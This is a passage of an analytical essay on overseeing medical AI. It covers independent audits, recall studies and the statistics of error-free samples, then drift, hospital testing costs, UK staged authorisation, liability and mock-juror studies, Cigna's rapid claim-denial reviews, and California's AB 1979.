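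| The model's inputs and training target as well | The cause of a fault and a possible remedy | Whether clinicians would have caught it |
| Records of what clinicians decided | Catch rates and wrongful overrides | Whether the AI alone would have led to better care |

Obermeyer's team had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health, and called this access a rare opportunity. The team wrote that researchers without a model's training data and objective can only guess why it treats groups differently. An outsider with just the scores could have shown that Black patients were sicker at a given score, but would have struggled to explain the gap or test a remedy.

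Access to the model matters less if the aim is to decide whether to use it. The Michigan team needed only scores and diagnoses to show that the sepsis model performed poorly. The information in the last row of the table is the most relevant to human oversight but also the hardest to get, because the hospital has to record the AI's original output, the clinician's decision and the eventual diagnosis.

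### Comparing products on the same patients

A hospital choosing between two products cannot safely compare the accuracy figures in their brochures, since each manufacturer tests on different patients. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by running seven systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy on the same images, taken from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Of 100 patients with the disease, the most sensitive system would miss about 14 and the least sensitive about 49.

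The researchers invited 23 companies, but only five took part. Firms that doubted their products had good reason to decline, so the untested systems may have been worse. The published results also did not reveal which system belonged to which company, so a hospital that read the study would learn that the choice of product matters a lot, but not which one to buy.

In 2023 Louis Plesner's group in Denmark compared four chest X-ray products by name on images from 2,040 patients. The products' sensitivity for a collapsed lung ranged from 63% to 90%. Such results go out of date when manufacturers update their software, so a buyer should ask which version the researchers tested.

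### Certificates and the companies that pay for them

A CE mark allows a manufacturer to sell a device in the EU, but it does not mean that independent researchers have tested the device. Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) looked for published evidence on 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found no peer-reviewed study of 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence of a possible effect on patient care, such as a changed diagnosis or treatment. A follow-up survey of 173 products, published in 2025, found peer-reviewed evidence for about two-thirds.

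A product with no published study may still have been tested, because notified bodies also examine confidential evidence. But hospitals cannot read that evidence, so they have to trust the notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays.

The breast-implant scandal at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how external audits can fail. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never checked the business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

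PIP deceived its certifier. Most faults in medical AI are probably honest mistakes, but an examiner who checks only what the manufacturer presents can miss those too. For example, a notified body that read Epic's own validation would have seen good results. The EU's 2017 device regulation now requires unannounced inspections at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

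A British health bill would let the MHRA assess and license devices itself instead of relying on private bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The American FDA already does this for many devices. Like the private bodies, it charges manufacturers fees, but a manufacturer that dislikes its decision cannot take the application to a competitor.

### Recalls in the first year

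A public regulator can also let faulty products through. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in *JAMA Health Forum*, covered 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them, or 6.3%, had 182 recalls between them. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

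Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which relies on similarity to an existing product and usually needs no new trial in patients. Optometry Times (2025) quotes Tinglong Dai, who led the recall study, as saying that regulators should require human studies before sale or let approvals expire unless evidence shows that the device works.

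The early recalls suggest that some faults were already present when the FDA authorised the devices, and that a test on patients might have found them. But manufacturers may also watch new products more closely, and more heavily used devices give people more chances to find a fault. Recalls, like the incident reports about TruDi, do not show how often patients come to harm. A recall can be a good sign, since it means somebody noticed the fault and acted. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

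Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which a somewhat lower share of authorised AI devices, 43 of 903 (4.8%), had been recalled. Both figures leave out devices that work poorly without anyone noticing. The first Epic sepsis model would not have appeared in either, because it was not FDA-authorised.

### How many cases without an error are enough

Suppose a reviewer checks 250 AI decisions and finds no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

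(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | The true rate could still be up to about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no serious errors among the 250 patients in the first phase of Utah's agreement with Doctronic would not rule out a serious error rate of one in 83. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the software would still have about a 78% chance of handling 250 cases without a serious error. A review of that size can expose software that fails often, but it provides little information about rare disasters.

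To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of cases, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. If one occurs, the auditor needs about 4,700 cases in total, with no second error, to support the same conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, close to the rate in the Nottingham experiment, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. An audit that relies on the same hurried clinicians whose oversight is in doubt can make the software look safer than it is. It would be better to have independent experts with more time review the cases, or to wait for the eventual diagnosis.

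### Small groups in large audits

Average results can hide poor performance in a minority of patients. In an audit of 1,000 patients, a group that makes up 5% of the total has only 50 members. Even if the software made no errors among those 50, its true error rate for the group could be almost 6%.

Sensitivity is harder still to measure, because only patients with the disease count. If 10% of the 50 patients have it, the auditor has five cases, and software that found all five could have a true sensitivity as low as 55%. In breast screening, about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, so an auditor would have to include about 8,300 women to expect 50 with cancer.

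Very large studies have the same problem. Dutta and colleagues examined 198,494 visits, of which 2,268 were by patients in the category "multiracial or other". Only ten of those 2,268 visits involved sepsis under one definition. The model's average precision for this group, a summary of how many of its alerts were correct, was 0.05, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.17. That interval is too wide to show whether the model was much worse for these patients than for others or about as good.

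Auditors need fewer patients if they collect past cases of the disease from the smaller group. Testing the software on 50 stored mammograms that show cancer in women from one minority would measure its sensitivity without 167,000 screenings. Measuring how many healthy women from that group the software recalls would require a separate sample.

### Drift and software updates

An audit describes one version of a product in one period, so its results can become outdated if performance drifts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model, used across the US Veterans Health Administration, whose alerts became less reliable as false alarms increased. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the sepsis model, but they monitored it for less than six months.

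Drift that makes software miss more disease is slow to detect. Suppose a breast unit screens 10,000 women a year, 60 of whom have cancer, and its software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The software now misses 12 cancers a year instead of 6. Because missed cancers are often found late, the unit could take well over a year to notice the change.

The share of women whom the software flags is quicker to monitor, because it requires no diagnoses. If the software normally flags 10%, it flags about 83 women a month. If a new scanner raised that number to 125, the increase would be noticeable within weeks. But the unit would still have to find out whether the extra flags were cancers or false alarms. And if a fault made the software miss some cancers but flag a similar number of extra healthy women, the total would stay about the same.

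Clinicians' responses can distort the figures too. Wong's team warned that a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the usual definition of sepsis counts as evidence of infection. The alert can then appear correct partly because of the orders it prompted. In other diseases, a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the predicted event, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

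Updates cause a related problem, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received version updates. If a hospital needs 3,000 clean cases for each version and the manufacturer updates the software every few months, the hospital could never reach that number before the next update. A sensible precaution is to test each new version on stored images with known diagnoses before switching to it. This would reveal large losses of accuracy within a day, but not the effects of changes in patients or scanners since the images were taken.

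Regulators have begun to approve some updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes which parts of the software it intends to change, within what limits, and how it will test the changes. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the FDA already uses such plans and that a British commission has recommended them.

### Who can afford to test

Much of this work falls to hospitals, and many do not do it. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey in which 65% of American hospitals reported using AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that were wealthier or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to run these tests.

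In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued guidance on using AI responsibly. They recommend that hospitals test AI, keep monitoring it as often as the risk warrants, and tell patients, where appropriate, when it directly affects their care. Following the guidance is not yet a condition of accreditation. If it became one, few hospitals could ignore it, because in almost every state they need accreditation to bill the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

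I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, considers the guidance a good start but doubts that many hospitals can follow it. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, he says that people at large hospital systems estimate that properly vetting one complex algorithm costs $300,000 to $500,000. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals. A strict rule could deny them AI where it might help most, such as when they have no specialist on site, while a lax rule would let them use it untested.

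Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. A hospital with 5,000 visits a year, 2.2% of them with sepsis, would see 110 cases. If its model found 60% of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between about 51% and 69%. A year of careful measurement might therefore not be enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points in sensitivity.

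Cohen recommends centralising evaluations more and sharing more of the results, since it is wasteful for hospitals to repeat the same evaluation and keep the results to themselves. The Biden administration favoured "assurance labs", private organisations that would vet algorithms for many hospitals at once. The Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes this approach, but had not fully set out an alternative when Cohen spoke.

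The results for the Epic model suggest which checks hospitals could share and which each would need to do itself. A shared laboratory could have discovered for all of them that version 1 relied on a poor definition of sepsis, but it could not have chosen the alert threshold, which differed widely between Michigan and Emory. Each hospital would still need to run a short silent test on its own patients, though it could build on the laboratory's findings.

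### Britain's plan for learner AI

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's summary, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the main idea is to make approval a continuing process rather than a single event. New AI models would first receive a limited authorisation, and hospitals would use them under close supervision. The regulator would grant a fuller authorisation once they had proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as a product remained in use.

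The public could also look up safety information about a device, including incidents, which would be useful, especially if incident counts came with the number of patients treated. HTN adds that manufacturers would report any decline in performance and could face fines for breaking the rules. Contracts would set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital must each provide, so that front-line staff do not carry the whole responsibility after the software arrives.

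The proposals respond to widespread dissatisfaction. In the commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more surveillance after sale. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of industry respondents said the rules restrict innovation, and it welcomes staged authorisation as a way to bring promising products to patients sooner.

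Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Some commitments are cautious, since the MHRA will only "explore" staged authorisation and additional enforcement powers. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) points out that no law changes immediately. The MHRA promised draft guidance on predetermined change control plans by December 2026, and a detailed timetable and a consultation on classifying AI devices by spring 2027. The third phase of its AI Airlock, a scheme for trying out regulation on real products, will focus on monitoring after sale.

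Staged authorisation fits the evidence better than a single approval, because tests before sale missed faults that appeared in use. Its value will depend on how many cases a product must complete before it can work unsupervised, and on who judges those cases. A standard of 250 cases without an error might be enough for decisions about an acne cream but not about a blood thinner.

HTN reports that early use could be limited to providers that can show they are ready for AI. This protects the first patients, but a product that works at a well-staffed teaching hospital may do worse elsewhere. The regulator would therefore need results from ordinary hospitals before granting full authorisation. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that supplied research to the commission, said the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale now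 needed.

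## Who is held responsible when a human signs off

An audit can show how often software is wrong, but a patient injured by the software also needs someone to be accountable for the injury. Some defenders of mandatory review therefore argue that a clinician should approve AI decisions even when approval does not make those decisions more accurate.

### The case for a named person

A doctor who makes a careless decision can face a lawsuit, a licensing board hearing and the loss of their licence, and has to explain the decision at each stage. Software holds no licence, and nobody can question it under oath about why it cleared a woman's mammogram. In California only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill discussed below. If no clinician had approved the all-clear, the woman might first have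 to work out whether the fault lay with the manufacturer, the hospital's settings or the scanner.

A named clinician is also someone a patient can talk to. A woman who needs a biopsy may want to ask how worried the radiologist is and whether it can wait until after a family wedding. The *Research Engagement Report* of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that people in its British consultations consistently expected to be able to speak to a person.

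Both benefits can exist even if the clinician catches no errors, but a hospital could also provide them without having a clinician approve every output. It could make one senior doctor answerable for the software and let patients book a call with a radiologist. The argument therefore supports having a responsible person more strongly than it supports having a human in the loop.

### What the public asked for

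Public demand is another reason to require review. In March and April 2026, the research company Ipsos held workshops for the Health Foundation, the charity that supplied research to the UK commission. The 78 participants (75 by the commission's account) broadly reflected the UK population and met online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. They heard from experts, looked at real uses of AI and discussed what regulators should prioritise.

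Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that accuracy was participants' top priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician with enough time. They saw human oversight as an important safeguard, above all for diagnosis, and would accept lighter rules for administrative tools only if robust oversight remained. They valued speed, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes support for AI as conditional on these safeguards.

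A larger poll is consistent with this. In Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*, 70% of the public preferred to have a human check AI outputs, even if results took longer.

Respondents to that question weighed a human check against speed. They were not asked whether they would still want the check if it made results less accurate, which is the hard case in the break-even arithmetic. The workshops suggest they might not, since participants ranked accuracy first and probably assumed that a human check would improve it. A government that required review only to satisfy public demand, without finding out whether it worked, would not be giving people what they asked for.

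### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The person who signs may also take the blame for faults they could not have seen. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

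One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. As Bainbridge described, the pilots were left with the task that automation could not handle, and here they were also blamed for failing at it.

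Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to medical law. They warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", legally answerable for an AI's recommendation without enough understanding or control of it. Suppose the mammogram software performs poorly on one kind of breast tissue and the manual omits this. If a radiologist accepts the software's all-clear and signs the report, a lawyer will identify the radiologist first.

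Clinicians seem to expect to be held responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covered the UK and Ireland in 2020, noted that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Health professionals told the UK commission that they might remain accountable in practice even where legal liability was unclear.

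This weakens the accountability argument, because blaming the wrong person can let those at fault escape responsibility. If only the radiologist who signed off is held liable, the manufacturer has less reason to fix the software and the hospital has less reason to shorten the radiologist's worklist.

### Dividing the liability

Defenders of human review can reply that a signature need not determine who pays for a claim. A hospital can sign a contract under which the manufacturer covers claims caused by software faults and the hospital covers claims caused by poor staffing or training. A large hospital group may manage to insist on such terms, but a small clinic will often have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

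Lawmakers can also place liability directly on manufacturers. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A mistake by someone else, such as a radiologist, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Proving a defect may still be difficult, because software that misses one cancer in ten may be working as well as its manufacturer promised.

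California came close to adopting a similar rule. A defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI already cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the 2026 bill AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the chain of responsibility. That would have removed much of the legal protection they get from blaming the clinician.

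The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* explains that the bill would also have barred hospitals from punishing a worker who overrode the software, even if a patient was harmed. A spokesman for the association told Capitol Weekly that the bill would insulate these workers from "remedial actions". That objection is reasonable, since some overrides are careless, but it does not apply to the clause about who may blame whom in court, which lawmakers could pass separately.

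### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have used invented lawsuits to study how juries might treat a clinician who disagrees with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality and the patient died after the delay.

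The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What jurors read | Share who sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
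| AI also missed it, and jurors saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but jurors were much more likely to blame the radiologist when he or she had overruled a correct AI. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rates corrects this impression.

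A radiologist who knew these results would have a strong reason to defer to the software whenever it flags something. A patient who loses some time to an extra scan that finds nothing is unlikely to sue, but if the radiologist wrongly dismisses a flag, the plaintiff can use it as evidence. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and adds that such deference causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests.

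In the German screening study, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the safety-net alerts. If fear of lawsuits had led them to accept these too, and they had recalled women at the same rate as after the alerts they did accept, about 580 more women would have had further tests. Some would have had cancer, but probably most would not.

The incentive is more mixed when the software gives an all-clear. Half of the jurors still blamed a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed, so a cautious radiologist might override an all-clear in a doubtful case. But agreeing with the AI offered some protection once jurors knew its error rate. That could make it less legally risky to skim an unmarked image, and the Nottingham readers performed worst on cancers that the software had not marked. In signal detection terms, fear of lawsuits changes a reviewer's response bias but does not improve their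 ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones.

### A second look, and a test in Germany

In March 2026, the same group published a follow-up that tested the brain-bleed case on 282 mock jurors. In both versions, the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

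A hospital could adopt double reading on this evidence alone, because it seems to make a wrong dismissal easier to defend. It might help patients less, since recording a first impression barely protected the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment from wrong AI output. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They used the scenario from a 2020 American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, in which an AI recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman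 with ovarian cancer, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the woman comes to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Average rating | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| American laypeople | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.73 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting AI advice that matched standard care than for accepting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally. These results suggest that the threat of lawsuits gives doctors little reason to reject unusual AI advice, although legal scholars had predicted that it would stop doctors from following such advice.

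Participants in all these studies read a short written case and already knew that the patient had been harmed. Unlike jurors in a real trial, they did not hear lawyers cross-examine rival experts or argue with each other before reaching a verdict. The experiments are better evidence that disagreeing with a correct AI counts against a doctor than of how often a doctor would lose in court.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

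The accountability argument assumes that the person who signs has made a decision. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system at the American insurer Cigna in which this was doubtful. The system concerned whether Cigna would pay for tests or treatment that patients had already received, not how they were diagnosed.

Cigna's system, PXDX, compares each procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it justified. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor to approve the denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 a working day. A former Cigna doctor said colleagues signed in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

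One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unappealed.

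Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, that its reviews never deny care because they happen after treatment, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In court it also disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers say the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

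That defence has some merit, because checking whether two codes match takes less time than reading a mammogram, and a doctor may have little to add if the list is right. But a doctor who sees only the codes cannot notice what the list leaves out, such as a patient's good reason for an unusual test. The doctor would then be approving the software's result without testing it.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for benefits under their insurance plans but let two others proceed, one alleging that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law. The patients say that state law requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, two named plaintiffs remain, Cigna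 has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court has set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Neither filing includes a finding on whether the doctors' reviews were genuine.

### California's AB 1979

On 30 September 2026, the day of the veto described above, California's governor signed AB 1979, a law on AI in patient care that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices and does not regulate insurers' claims software. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the text. The new section 22758.5 of the state's Business and Professions Code contains one duty and two bans:

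- Practices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI decision support informs a patient's care.
- They may not use AI to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in clinical work that legally requires a licence.
- They may not let AI perform such work independently.

Trainees on supervised courses may still use these tools. The section does not apply to paperwork and messages that involve no professional judgement, such as appointment reminders. Medical boards can act against physicians who break the rules, and licensing boards can seek a court order when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice.

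The ban on independent work would probably rule out a service like Doctronic's in its later stages, when prescriptions go out before a doctor sees them. The ban's effect on an eye test that the FDA has authorised to work without a clinician is less clear, and depends on whether giving the screening result legally requires a licence.

The duty is much weaker than the one lawmakers first considered. An earlier *Legislative Analysis* (2026) by the Medical Board of California describes the April version, which would have required practices to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. It would also have required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that lawmakers first replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", then deleted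 the rule against relying solely on the software and reduced the duty to "reasonable steps". They also removed the April version's civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

Under the April wording, a medical practice would have broken the law if its doctor approved fifty AI recommendations without reading them, because nobody had exercised judgement. The final wording lets the practice argue that the doctor was free to read each one and chose not to.

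Many hospitals and business groups opposed the bill, and they had a point about the earlier drafts. A duty to ensure that doctors use their judgement could make a practice liable for one doctor's lapse, even though the practice cannot know what a doctor is thinking. A duty to give doctors the time and information to use their judgement would have met that objection. Neither the final section nor Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets a minimum review time or a caseload limit. A medical board could still argue that a doctor with one second per case has lost the ability to exercise judgement, but it would have to establish this case by case.

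The bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, cited the biased-model experiment by Jabbour and colleagues as evidence that a human in the loop is "not a panacea".

### Records that would show a real review

Section 22758.5 does not require practices to record how clinicians review AI output, so a board that suspected rubber-stamping might find little evidence. Most of that evidence would be easy to collect, because the software that displays a case can log what the clinician does with it. Cigna already sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had handled, and those scorecards helped ProPublica report the story.

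| Record | What suggests a real review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a case to signing it | Enough time to read what was on the screen, and a separate signature for each case | A clinician may leave a case open during a phone call |
| Images and notes opened | The clinician looked at evidence beyond the AI's summary | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| Override rate | Overrides are at least roughly as common as the AI's error rate would suggest | Some overrides are wrong |
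| Outcomes of overrides and of a sample of accepted outputs | Overrides turn out right more often than wrong | The true diagnosis may take years to emerge |

A very low override rate is informative if the hospital knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer signs off on 1,000 cases without overriding any. By the rule of three, the reviewer's true override rate is unlikely to be above 0.3%. At that rate, even if every override corrected an error, the reviewer would catch no more than about 6% of the errors.

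A normal override rate proves less. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches half of them and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs will record about 35 overrides, of which 25 are right. Another reviewer could reach 35 by overriding at random but would correct only one or two errors. Only the outcomes distinguish the two reviewers. A target for overrides would encourage random overriding, so a hospital should use the rate to decide whose work to examine, not whom to reward or punish.

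The hospital also needs to follow up some of the outputs that reviewers accepted. About 25 errors remain in the first reviewer's 965 accepted cases. A random sample of 100 would contain two or three of them, enough to show that errors are getting through but too few to measure the catch rate precisely. Planted test cases could provide the remaining data needed to measure it.

Clinicians may fear that such logs will be used mainly against them, and a lawyer could cite a four-second review against the doctor who signed. The doctor could use the same log to show that the hospital had scheduled 60 mammograms for that hour, as evidence that the hospital shares the blame.
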